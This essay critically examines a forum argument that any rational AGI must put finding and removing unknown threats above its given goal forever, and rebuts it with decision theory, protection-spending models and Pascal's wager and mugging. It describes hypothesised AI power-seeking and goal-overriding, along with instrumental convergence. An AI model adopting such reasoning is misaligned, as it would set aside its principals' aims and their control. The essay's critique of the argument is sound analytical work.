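# Must a rational agent act on threats it cannot rule out? Unknown unknowns, precaution and threat minimisation as a goal

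## What does it mean to ignore a threat that cannot be ruled out?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it does not know what will happen. An agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm, a government or a machine. Philosophers, economists and regulators have asked how much an agent should give up to guard against harms that it can describe only poorly or has not thought of at all. Harms that nobody has thought of are popularly called "unknown unknowns".

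A threat, in this debate, is a possible event that would leave an agent's goal less well achieved. Whether an event is a threat therefore depends on the goal, so hail can threaten a fruit grower but not a coal miner. A harm that another agent announces in order to change one's behaviour, as a blackmailer does, is a strategic threat, which is a separate matter. No agent can prove that it has listed every threat to its goal. An argument that has circulated on internet forums about artificial intelligence draws major conclusions from this fact, though most people draw few.

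### The threat-priority argument

The argument appears in its shortest form in *AGI is impossible to control*, a post on Futurium, a discussion site of the European Commission. The post was online by 11 January 2024, when a reader replied to it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. The post tries to refute the belief that such a machine would do what people ask and form no goals of its own. The author imagines the machine starting from "I don't know what I don't know", inferring that there may be threats it does not know about, and concluding "I must find and eliminate threats".

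The same reasoning appears in comment threads on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, as an objection to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go together with any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). The argument is that a machine that understands unknown unknowns cannot know whether there are threats. It adds the premise that a threat "cannot be ignored by definition", because anything an agent could ignore would not be a threat. The machine would therefore work on reducing threats forever, whatever goal its makers had given it.

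With the hidden premises written in, the threat-priority argument runs as follows.

1. An agent can never show that it has thought of every possibility.
2. So there may be threats to its goal that it has not thought of.
3. A threat, by definition, is something an agent cannot ignore.
4. So any chance of a threat above zero obliges the agent to act against it.
5. This obligation outranks every other aim the agent has.
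6. No amount of searching removes the doubt the agent started with, so the obligation never ends.

The conclusion is that every rational agent, whatever it wants, must put finding and removing threats first, without end. That is a very ambitious conclusion. Under *god vs ai scientifically*, a LessWrong post about a "fundamental ought", one commenter remarked that such an ought would have to be a universally compelling argument, that is, one that would move any mind regardless of its wants. The threat-priority argument would have to be exactly that. (The Futurium author also maintains that objective norms may exist which nobody has yet discovered, which is a further claim and needs its own defence.)

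Few people would dispute the opening claims that an agent's list of possibilities may be incomplete and that the missing possibilities may include threats. The first questionable claim is the one about what an agent cannot ignore.

### Three ways to ignore a threat

A baker whose only goal is to bake as many loaves as she can may ignore the threat of her oven failing in three ways. She may never have thought of it. She may have considered it and given it a credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) of zero, which means she is certain it won't happen. Or she may know that the oven could fail but bake just as she would have anyway, because every precaution available to her would lose more loaves than it would save.

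Failing to notice a threat and giving it zero credence are easy to confuse, since both leave the baker unprepared, but economists who model ignorance distinguish them. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) quotes Burkhard Schipper, an economist at the University of California, Davis, who calls it "nonsensical" to explain a zero probability by one's own unawareness of the event. Anyone who gives that explanation is already thinking about the event.

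Suppose somebody asks the baker whether she has considered that the oven might fail. If the idea is new to her, she learns that her picture of the day was incomplete, and she may well revise her beliefs. If she had already considered it and was certain it would not happen, the question gives her no information and should leave her as certain as before. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) uses this contrast to explain why its model of changing beliefs needs unawareness and could not use zero probabilities instead.

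*Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2013) sets out how the difference also shows in choices. An event is null for an agent if what she would get in that event never affects which option she prefers. For the baker who is certain that her oven will work, the event that it fails is null, but the event that it works is not, since all her plans depend on it. For the baker who has never thought about the matter, both events are null.

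The premise that an agent cannot ignore a threat has some force if "ignore" means not noticing the threat or giving it zero credence. A failed oven ruins the bread even if the baker never thought about it or was certain it would keep running. But the only question in dispute is whether a baker who has noticed the danger and given it some credence may decide that it should not change what she does. The first two cases don't answer that question, but they make the premise seem obvious.

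Defining "threat" doesn't settle the matter either. If a threat is any possible event that would leave the goal less well achieved, then oven failure is a threat, but whether to act against it is still an open question. If a threat is an event that an agent must act against, then no agent may ignore one, but "I don't know what I don't know" no longer gives any reason to think that the agent faces one. The argument depends on the wide meaning to establish that there may be unknown threats, and on the narrow meaning to get from there to "I must".

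A defender could make the weaker claim that there may be events an agent has not thought of that would call for action if the agent knew about them. That is surely true, but it does not follow that the agent should act now. Similarly, a patient with an undetected illness would have reason to take a certain medicine if she knew about the illness, but this does not mean she should take every medicine available while she is unaware of it.

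### The first replies

Forum readers raised several objections early on. One LessWrong commenter granted that an AGI might become irrationally fixated on threats it could not quantify, or even identify, but suggested that it might equally well assign probabilities to them and keep calculating how best to pursue its goals. Granting this does not weaken the objection, because the argument is about what a rational agent must do, and an irrational fixation would be no evidence about that.

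Another reply was that an AGI, like a human, can ignore threats and perhaps perish as a result. It added that general intelligence does not exclude strategic mistakes, and that the machine might value its present task more than its survival. The point about survival is right. A space probe built to send back measurements as it falls into a planet has little use for precautions that would keep it out of the atmosphere. But this only counts against a version of the argument that treats every threat as a threat to the agent's existence. The probe still faces threats to its task, such as a jammed antenna, and the defender can restate the argument in terms of those.

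In a reply to the Futurium post, Kristijonas Cyras called the third step of the argument a non sequitur. He added that the post gets the field of AI alignment backwards, since one of the field's main premises is that an AGI *will* come up with goals of its own. He granted that the conclusion resembles the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would adopt many of the same means, such as staying in operation. Here he cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that a robot cannot bring the coffee if it is dead. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds the strong form of this thesis unproven.

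Russell's robot has an instrumental goal of staying intact, meaning that staying intact matters only as a means to something else, here fetching the coffee. The robot therefore has a reason to look both ways before it crosses the road, but no reason to spend the afternoon searching the neighbourhood for hazards, since that would also keep it from fetching the coffee. If threats matter to an agent because of its goal, the goal also limits how much time and effort the agent should devote to them.

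A longer dispute took place in the comments on *Alignment is not intelligent*, a LessWrong post with a similar argument. The post argues that no intelligent agent can be sure its goal will stay the same, so it should prepare for every goal it might come to have, which amounts to seeking power. To support this, the author describes an agent that makes cups and knows that its goal will change to making paperclips at New Year. The agent can only press a button that starts a paperclip factory, which begins producing six hours later. The author expects an intelligent agent to care when it presses the button. A commenter who disagreed replied that the agent has no preference, because it counts only cups and every option yields the same number of them.

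The commenter is right about the agent as the author described it, and the point also applies to unknown threats. An unimagined event can only be a threat to the cup-maker if it would affect cups. The author replies that a smarter agent would notice there may be things far more important than cups, but this assumes a standard of importance that the cup-maker does not have.

The same author has a better example, but it works against the larger conclusion. A traveller with limited room in a backpack finds a mysterious object that may be useful, harmful or neither. The author suggests that finding out can sometimes be worth the burden of carrying it. That is true, but "sometimes" means that the traveller compares what she might gain with the space she gives up, and leaves some objects behind. If this counts as ignoring them, it doesn't reflect badly on her reasoning.

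Both posts also cite a chatbot's agreement as support, ChatGPT's in one and Claude's in the other. The commenter in the cup debate was unimpressed, arguing that people can convince these systems of a lot of things if they push enough.

### Risk, ambiguity and unawareness

An agent often has no probabilities to assign, or only lower-quality ones, so the advice to "assign probabilities and carry on" is not always easy to follow. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) divides the economics of uncertainty into three branches, which study risk, ambiguity and unawareness.

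Someone who rolls a fair die faces risk. She can list the six results and knows that each has a probability of one in six. Someone who draws a ball from an urn of red and black balls, without knowing how many there are of each, faces ambiguity. She can list the possible results but does not know their probabilities. The economist Frank Knight discussed the difference in 1921, and Daniel Ellsberg made the urns famous in 1961. Ellsberg found that people tend to prefer bets on an urn whose mix they know, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

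Unawareness goes further, since the possibility is not on the list. In 1970 no doctor who examined a patient with a failing immune system could have considered AIDS, which doctors first described in 1981. Doctors in 1970 had no belief about the disease, not even that it was improbable. A careful doctor might still have suspected that some diseases were missing from the textbooks. This is awareness of unawareness, which means knowing that there are possibilities one has not conceived of, without knowing which. The threat-priority argument starts from this awareness. Economists have built formal models of it, but it is hard to say whether an agent in this condition can assign a sensible number to what it is missing.

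### Weighing a threat

Where an agent does have credences, the standard account of rational choice tells her to maximise expected utility. The utility of an outcome is a number for how good it is by the agent's own goal. To find the expected utility of an action, she takes each possible outcome, multiplies its utility by her credence that the action will lead to it, and adds up the results:

EU(action) = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + … + pₙ × uₙ

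Here p₁ is her credence in the first outcome, u₁ is its utility, and so on down the list. The credences sum to 1.

Suppose that the baker makes 200 loaves on a normal day and none if the oven fails, that she counts each loaf as one unit of utility, and that her credence in a failure today is 1 per cent. If she simply starts baking, her expected utility is

0.99 × 200 + 0.01 × 0 = 198.

She could instead inspect the oven first. Suppose an inspection makes failure impossible but takes the time she needs to bake 10 loaves, so that she gets 190 for certain. With a credence of 1 per cent in failure, she can expect 198 loaves from baking straight away, so she should start baking. With a credence of 10 per cent, that number drops to 180, and she should inspect. In neither case has she overlooked the threat or treated it as impossible. At 1 per cent she ignores it in the sense that she has weighed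 it and found that it should not change what she does. The threat-priority argument must rule out this kind of ignoring.

The usual argument that this way of choosing is rational appeals to coherence. Decision theorists call an agent coherent if her preferences do not contradict one another or lead her into a sure loss. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. If she starts with cocoa, she will pay a penny to swap it for coffee, another to swap the coffee for tea and a third to swap the tea for cocoa. She then has the drink she started with and is three pence poorer. Inconsistent credences can also lead to a sure loss. A man with a credence of 0.6 in rain tomorrow and also 0.6 in no rain will think 60p a fair price both for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and for one that pays £1 if it does not. If he buys both, he spends £1.20 and collects £1 whatever the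 weather.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and later Leonard Savage, proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few such consistency conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. Not everyone accepts all the conditions, and the best-known source of doubt is Ellsberg's urns. Many people would rather bet on red from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on red from an urn with an unknown mix of the two, and they also prefer the first urn when betting on black. No single set of credences fits both preferences, because red and black from the unknown urn would each need a credence below one half, but the two credences must add up to 1. Some theorists conclude that these people are making a mistake, and others that the conditions are too strict.

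More important for the threat-priority argument, coherence places almost no limit on what an agent wants. A man who cares only about checking locks can be perfectly coherent, and so can the baker who starts baking without an inspection. Coherence therefore permits agents to put threats first but does not require it. Anyone who thinks rationality does require it must be relying on a further requirement, and none of the three steps on Futurium provides one.

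### Should every possibility get some credence?

A defender of the argument might look for that requirement in regularity, the rule that a rational agent should give no genuine possibility a credence of zero. Many philosophers accept this rule. Statisticians know a similar rule as Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

One reason for the rule is that if an agent updates by Bayes' theorem, no evidence can raise a credence of zero. Her new credence in a hypothesis is her old credence multiplied by a factor that reflects how well the hypothesis predicted the evidence, and zero multiplied by any factor is zero. A baker who followed the theorem and started out certain that her oven could not fail could stand in front of a cold oven full of raw dough and remain certain. Another reason is that, with zero credence in a failure,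 she should see nothing wrong with a bet that she might lose and could not gain from, such as one in which she loses the bakery if the oven fails and wins nothing if it works.

The objections are mostly technical, but they are serious. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin infinitely many times. Heads every time is possible, but its probability must be smaller than 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the only ordinary non-negative number smaller than all of these is zero. Some defenders of regularity answer that the probability is infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. The philosopher Timothy Williamson objects that this does not help. Let x be the probability that every toss from the second onwards lands heads. For every toss from the first onwards to land heads, the first must land heads too, so the probability is x/2. But both are endless runs of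 heads from a fair coin, so Williamson argues that they should be equally probable, and x = x/2 only if x is zero. Defenders deny that the two runs must be equally probable, because the run starting at the first toss requires one more head.

Regularity is also hard to reconcile with the textbook rule for learning from evidence. Under that rule, an agent who observes something becomes certain that it happened, and so gives zero credence to the possibility that it didn't, even though she might have misread a dial. Some philosophers have amended the rule so that an agent can learn from evidence without becoming certain of it.

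Unawareness also limits where the rule applies. An agent can neither follow nor break it with respect to a disease that nobody has imagined, because she has no credence in that disease, not even a credence of zero. She can at most give some credence to there being something she has not thought of.

Suppose that she does, and that regularity is correct. The defender can then reasonably say that the chance of an unknown threat is above zero, but the claim that any such chance obliges the agent to act still has no support. Regularity concerns what an agent should believe, and the baker who assigns a chance of 1 per cent already complies with it. She would also comply if she assigned a chance of one in a billion, and she would then have even less reason to inspect the oven.

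## How much protection does expected value recommend when the stakes are finite?

The baker could only inspect her oven or leave it alone, but most protection comes in degrees. A householder can fit one lock or five, and a firm can hire any number of guards. Economists usually apply a marginal rule, under which an agent keeps buying protection as long as the next unit reduces the expected loss by more than the unit costs.

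*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) applies the rule to an invented maker of household appliances. The firm faces a 20 per cent chance of a break-in to one of its databases, which would cost $100 million, so its expected loss is $20 million. Spending z million dollars on security divides that chance by 1 + z. The first million therefore saves $10 million, the second $3.3 million, the third $1.7 million and the fourth exactly $1 million, which is what it costs. A fifth would save less than $0.7 million, so the firm should stop at four. It then has good reason to accept the remaining 4 per cent chance of losing $100 million.

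Economists call spending to make a bad outcome less likely "self-protection". Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker published the classic model of it in 1972. *The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) shows that the choice between more and less protection depends on how the benefit of better odds compares with what the agent gives up by paying for them, whether the outcome is good or bad.

### A worked model

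A small model with invented numbers shows what the rule implies for the threat-priority argument. An agent has R units of resources. It spends y of them on protection and the rest on its goal, and each unit spent on the goal yields one unit of utility. Without protection, it has a probability p of losing everything. After it has bought y units of protection, that probability is

p × e^(−ky)

where e is about 2.718 and k measures how well protection works. If k is 0.1, ten units of protection cut the danger to about 37 per cent of its original size, and ten more cut it to 37 per cent of what is left. The agent's expected utility is its chance of escaping ruin times the output it would then have:

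EU(y) = (1 − p × e^(−ky)) × (R − y)

One more unit of protection lowers the probability of ruin by about p × k × e^(−ky), and each bit of that reduction protects R − y units of output. The cost is one unit of output, but the agent misses that unit only if it escapes ruin, since otherwise it would have lost it anyway. It should therefore buy protection up to the point where

p × k × e^(−ky) × (R − y) = 1 − p × e^(−ky)

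The left side (the benefit) falls as y rises, and the right side (the cost) grows. So if the first unit is not worth buying, no later unit is either. At y = 0 the benefit is pkR and the cost is 1 − p, so the agent should spend nothing whenever

p ≤ 1 / (1 + kR)

With R = 100 and k = 0.1, the cut-off is 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent. Against a threat of 1 per cent, the first unit of protection would save 0.1 units of expected output and use up 0.99, so the agent should buy none. Against a threat of 50 per cent, it should buy about 15.5 units, which cuts the probability of ruin to about 10.6 per cent and raises expected output from 50 units to about 75.5. It should stop there despite the remaining risk, because more protection would lower expected output.

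### When the right amount is nothing

An agent that gives the threat a 1 per cent chance and knows of a protection that works still does best to spend nothing on it. The fourth step of the threat-priority argument, that any chance above zero obliges the agent to act, is therefore false for an agent that maximises expected utility.

A defender might reply that small threats add up, which is a good point when one measure guards against many of them. Twenty independent threats of 1 per cent each give a combined chance of ruin of about 18 per cent. If the same protection works against all twenty, the agent should buy about 6 units. If each threat needs its own protection, the agent should still buy none.

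A more cautious agent would have a lower cut-off. Suppose the agent values output by its square root, so that it cares more about avoiding ruin than about adding to a large output. The cut-off then falls to 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent, and the agent still devotes nothing to protection against a 1 per cent threat. But caution does not always favour protection. In Ehrlich and Becker's model, someone who pays for protection and suffers the loss anyway ends up poorer than if she had paid nothing, so a person who dreads the worst outcome has a reason to keep her money. Bleichrodt (2022), in *The prevention puzzle*, calls the effect of risk aversion on prevention complex and notes that economists have struggled to get clear predictions from even this simple model.

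Protection can also be a bad investment when the danger is great. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, study a firm that can pay to make a set of data harder to break into. In one version of their model, the most exposed data are also the hardest to protect. With $400,000 at stake and their chosen value for how well security spending works, the firm should spend nothing if the chance that an attack succeeds is below about 10 per cent or above about 70 per cent. They give the example of a company trying to sell one of its divisions, where so many people may know about the sale that even a little secrecy would cost too much.

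The same is true of an agent that has no idea what would protect it. In the worked model, such an agent's k is close to zero. With R = 100, lowering k from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the cut-off from 9.1 per cent to about 91 per cent, and when k is zero the agent should spend nothing even if ruin is certain. This matters for unknown threats, because knowing only that "there may be something I have not thought of" does not help the agent choose what to buy. A shipowner who hears only that her ship may face some unknown danger could pay for lifeboats, armed guards or vaccines, but she has no reason to think that any particular one of them will help.

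General precautions, such as savings, spare parts and backup copies, help against many dangers, including some that nobody has imagined. For these precautions k is above zero, and the agent should buy them until the next unit would cost more than it saves. It may also be worth investigating what would help, but the value of that investigation needs to be discussed separately.

### What a larger budget changes

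An agent with more resources has more to lose, so it has more reason to protect them. For a threat of 1 per cent and k = 0.1, the best amount to spend on protection changes with resources as follows:

| Resources | Spending on protection | Share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 990 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,700 | about 10 | 0.37 per cent |
| 10,000 | about 23 | 0.23 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | about 69 | 0.007 per cent |

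An agent that maximises expected value should start putting resources into protection when it has just over 990 units. As its resources grow, the amount it should put into protection keeps rising, but that amount as a share of its resources peaks at about 0.37 per cent and then falls towards zero. The share falls because 23 units of protection cut the danger to a tenth however large the agent's resources are, so once resources are large, an agent with ten times as much needs only about 23 more units of protection.

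The falling share depends on the assumption that the same spending protects any amount of resources equally well. This is realistic for a password, but not for a farmer who has to fence every field. If an agent with twice the resources has to spend twice as much for the same safety, the share stays the same. Under the original assumption, the share falls even for a cautious agent. The agent that values output by its square root should spend about 30 units out of 10,000 and about 76 out of 1,000,000.

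### When protection takes most of the budget

In the worked model, even a very likely disaster never justifies spending most of the agent's resources. If ruin is certain without protection, an agent with 100 units and k = 0.1 should spend only about 22. More effective protection can also reduce the best amount to spend. Against a threat of 50 per cent, raising k from 0.1 to 1 cuts that amount from 15.5 units to 3.9, because a little spending then provides a lot of protection.

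The agent should never spend more than half of what it has. By the condition above, when y = R/2, another unit is worth buying only if p × (1 + kR/2) is greater than e^(kR/2). That cannot happen, since e^x is never smaller than 1 + x and p is never greater than 1. Protection in this model guards only the unspent budget, so buying more protection leaves less to guard.

This limit disappears if safety now also guards everything the agent would produce later. Suppose the agent keeps this year's output either way, but a disaster at the end of the year would destroy a future worth V units. Its expected utility is then

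EU(y) = (R − y) + (1 − p × e^(−ky)) × V

and, if it buys any protection, the best amount is y = ln(kpV) / k, up to the whole budget. (Here ln is the natural logarithm.) With R = 100, k = 0.1 and a threat of 1 per cent, the agent should buy nothing until the future is worth more than 1,000 units, or ten times its budget. It should spend half its budget once the future is worth about 148,000 units, and all of it at about 22 million. So even a small threat with a finite loss can justify putting everything into protection for a time.

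Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses a model of this kind, in which people risk losing the rest of their lives. United States agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. In his main case, Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction from AI within ten years. He also assumes that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's national income would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8 per cent of national income every year for the decade. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present population, it rises to 29.5 per cent.

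Jones's approximate formula, which holds only while spending is small, implies that richer societies should spend a larger share of their income, because extra consumption loses value as people grow richer while their remaining years keep their value. Jones also ran 10 million simulations of his model with different values for the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other unknowns. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of national income, but it was zero in about a third of the runs, typically because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

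Growiec and Prettner (2025) use a different method in *The Economics of p(doom)* and get a similarly large number. They calculate that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even if that risk were as low as 1 per cent. They conclude that the world vastly underinvests in AI safety. However, their calculation assumes that the payment removes the risk completely, so it does not show how much to spend on safety measures that might fail. Jones's estimate is a better guide to spending because it includes an assumption about what the money achieves, although that assumption is largely a guess.

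Such large budgets can be consistent with a well-known result from computer security. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of security measures, a firm should never spend more than about 37 per cent of its expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this to safeguards for AI agents and treats any programme that spends more than about a third of the expected harm as over-insured. That is too strong as a general rule, because Gordon and Loeb assume that security has no fixed costs and exclude catastrophic losses. *Investing in Cybersecurity* also cites later work in which the limit fails. Even where it holds, the limit is a share of the expected loss, which may be far larger than the agent's budget. An agent that spends 50 of its 100 units to protect a future worth 148,000 from a 1 per cent threat is spending about 3 per cent of its expected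 loss.

The largest finite stakes in this literature come from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom estimates that the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, could support about 10^23 human beings, so each second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. He still puts reducing existential risk ahead of developing technology quickly. An existential risk is one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently destroy most of its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would waste at most about 1 per cent of the time available. He concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a longer delay than that. For a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible, he reduces the duty to maximise utility to the maxim "Minimize existential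 risk!"

Expected value comes closest to supporting the threat-priority argument here, but the conclusion depends on what the agent wants. Bostrom considers a utilitarian whose duties are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. If nobody alive today will live to see the stars settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person in the present population. He writes that preventing it is then very important but not "completely dominating", and it has to compete with work on poverty and disease. If some people alive today might live that long, this utilitarian also has a reason to want faster progress, since those people could die of old age first. An agent with a short-lived goal, such as a space probe whose mission ends in an hour, has no long future to protect.

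A long future also doesn't support the claim that the work of removing threats never ends. V stands for what the agent will produce later. If the agent spent its whole budget on protection every year, it would produce nothing and have no valuable future to protect.

### What the model assumes

The worked model takes p as known. An agent that worries about a threat it has never imagined has no obvious value of p to use, and different guesses could fall on either side of the cut-off.

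The model also assumes the loss is finite. In the version with a long future, the agent should start buying protection once kpV is greater than 1. If V has no limit, any k and p above zero will meet that condition, however small.

Finally, protection in the model has no drawback except its price, whereas real precautions often create new dangers. Window bars that keep burglars out may also trap a family in a fire, and a householder who counts that risk may find that the bars are not worth having even if they are free.

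## What if the possible loss has no limit?

In an expected-utility sum, a loss of a thousand trillion units at a credence of one in a trillion counts as much as a certain loss of 1,000 units. If losses can be of any size, then for every credence above zero there is a loss large enough to produce the same expected loss. A defender of the threat-priority argument can use this to save its fourth step, that any chance of a threat obliges the agent to act. Nobody can rule out that an unknown threat is vast, so even a tiny credence in a vast threat might outweigh everything the agent would give up to guard against it.

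This reasoning relies on a view philosophers call fanaticism, which is that even the tiniest probability of a large enough gain or loss can outweigh any certain moderate one. Some philosophers accept this view because the alternatives also have consequences that are hard to believe.

### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that a rational person should "wager for God", which meant living in a way that fosters belief. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, sets out the choice like this:

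| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₂ |
| Wager against God | f₁ | f₃ |

The infinite entry is salvation, and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are ordinary finite utilities. If p is the person's credence that God exists, then

EU(for) = p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₂ = ∞

EU(against) = p × f₁ + (1 − p) × f₃, which is finite.

Any p above zero gives the same answer, so evidence against God makes no difference unless it justifies complete certainty that God does not exist. One can adapt the argument to threats by assigning an infinite loss to the case where the threat is real and the agent has taken no precautions against it.

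Denis Diderot objected in the eighteenth century that there is more than one possible god. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, the rival could be any other source of infinite reward, not only a god. It could also be a "perverse master" who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. An agent who gives that possibility some credence has a chance of infinite reward whichever way she wagers. If the punishment is infinite too, her calculation adds ∞ and −∞, and the result is undefined. Some of Pascal's defenders reply that one can wager on a god in general, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* rejects this solution.

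Infinite threats raise the same difficulty. A woman who seals herself in a bunker against one infinite disaster cannot rule out another that would strike only people in bunkers.

Hájek himself argues that the wager fails even if there is only one possible god. Suppose a man tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected utility as wagering for God outright. So does wagering for God only if a die lands six, or only if a lottery ticket wins. A man who ignores the question and goes for a beer still has some chance of ending up a believer, so his expected utility is infinite too. Every act has the same expected utility, so the wager gives no reason to choose one over another.

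*Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* defends Pascal on this point. Someone who kept rolling the die would eventually roll a six and wager for God, so it makes sense to skip the rolling and wager now. But this assumes she has a reason to roll again after a failure. If all her options have the same infinite expectation, the wager doesn't give her one.

A better repair is to change the arithmetic. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) uses hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers with infinite ones of many sizes. A chance p of an infinite prize is then worth p times the prize, so wagering for God outright beats tossing a coin to decide whether to wager. *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (Bartha 2007) instead uses relative utilities. Hájek also discusses George Schlesinger's simpler rule of choosing whichever option makes the infinite prize most likely.

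Under a repair like this, an agent who faces an infinite loss should make that loss as unlikely as possible, whatever finite sacrifice that takes. This is close to the conclusion of the threat-priority argument. But it follows only if the agent knows which acts make the loss less likely and has no chance of an infinite gain to set against it. The repairs do not help with the many-gods objection.

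### Pascal's mugging

Very large finite stakes can also cause trouble. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a compact way to write enormous numbers. With two arrows, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of that many threes. The number in the threat has four arrows and is far larger still.

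The puzzle arises because the notation is so compact. Under Solomonoff induction, an idealised theory of how to learn from evidence, the starting probability of a hypothesis halves with each extra binary digit in the shortest program that describes it. One more arrow takes only a few digits, so it barely lowers the probability, but it makes the number of victims incomparably larger. A person would probably dismiss the mugger, but Yudkowsky, who works on AI, worried that a machine built to follow such calculations would let these remote possibilities dominate its decisions.

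In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), the mugger makes a promise instead of a threat. He has forgotten his gun, so he asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to return its value many times over. Pascal's utility rises without limit with the number of happy days he lives, and the 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him. The mugger says he has magic powers, and Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep any promise, however large, at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because he expects to gain about 100 happy days and lose only one.

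### Reasons to refuse the mugger

The simplest reply is that credence should fall as the promised reward rises. If Pascal's credence that he will receive N days is never more than c/N for some fixed number c, his expected gain is never more than c days, whatever the mugger promises. He reasons roughly this way earlier in the dialogue, when he allows a one in 1,000 chance of getting back 100 livres but rates his chance of seeing 20,000 livres much lower. On this reply, his mistake is to accept the same credence for promises of every size.

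It is reasonable to be more suspicious of larger promises, since a liar can name a large number as easily as a small one. It is harder to explain why credence should fall in proportion to the number, even when the number is 3^^^^3. Yudkowsky considered a penalty on hypotheses that require huge amounts of computation, but called it a hack. The same penalty would favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because that universe would take less computation.

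Another reply is that the opposite outcome is just as likely. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might cause vast suffering outside a simulation, but might equally prevent it. Likewise, the mugger might kill the people only if he gets the money. A second commenter answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, so the threat is some evidence about what the mugger will do. Others doubted that this holds for someone who claims not to be an ordinary human and has an obvious motive to lie. Even so, the reply helps an agent with unlimited utility only if the two possibilities cancel exactly. If one is even slightly more likely, the 3^^^^3 lives will outweigh every other consideration.

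Another reply is that a policy of never giving in leaves people with less reason to make strategic threats like the mugger's. As a commenter on the post noticed, if an agent pays, anyone can control it by naming big numbers, and people would hear about it.

Saving five dollars cannot justify refusing when 3^^^^3 lives may be at stake, so refusing is justified only if it reduces the danger to those lives. Suppose an agent known to pay attracts 100 muggers, each of whom wants five dollars, while an agent known to refuse attracts one. If the payer has only 50 dollars, she can pay ten muggers and must turn 90 away, which leaves 90 times as many threats unmet as the refuser leaves. So if every mugger is equally likely to have the powers he claims, refusing can be the better policy even for an agent that takes tiny probabilities seriously, but this depends on how muggers respond to it.

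### Threats that nobody issues

Most unknown threats do not come from a mugger. An asteroid is no more likely to hit the Earth because people are known to spend money on deflecting asteroids, so the point about policy does not apply. The suspicion of liars does not apply either, since nobody chose the size of the loss to frighten the agent. Larger disasters may still be less likely than smaller ones, but whether their probability falls fast enough to keep the expected loss small is an empirical question.

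The point about opposite threats applies better to unknown unknowns. Someone who knows only that an unimagined event might destroy something vast has no mugger to tell her which action would prevent it. Building a bunker might help, or it might cause the disaster. If she has no reason to think either outcome is more likely, the possibility of disaster gives her no reason to build the bunker.

That reply fails once she has some evidence, however weak, that an action helps. *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* presents such a mugging, based on plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic credences about how everyday actions could affect it, rather than on magic. The probabilities are infinitesimally low, but the future of humanity is at stake, so a fanatic would have to take the argument seriously.

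### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that avoiding fanaticism in a theory of choice has drawbacks. In their story, a dying person receives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years but works only with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years, with a probability 0.1 per cent lower again, and continues in the same way.

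| Number of trades | Years of happy life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | about 0.998 |
| 3 | 1,000 | about 0.997 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade makes the payoff ten times as large and barely lowers its probability, so each seems worth accepting. But after 50,000 trades the person has exchanged a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death that night.

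The three possible responses to this are to accept a timid theory, a reckless one or a non-transitive one. A theory is timid if, for some payoff, no increase in its size, however large, makes up for a slight drop in its probability. Someone with a timid theory turns down one of the devil's trades. A theory is reckless if, for any certain payoff and any probability above zero, some larger finite payoff at that probability is better. Beckstead and Thomas note that recklessness is nearly the same as what others call fanaticism. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

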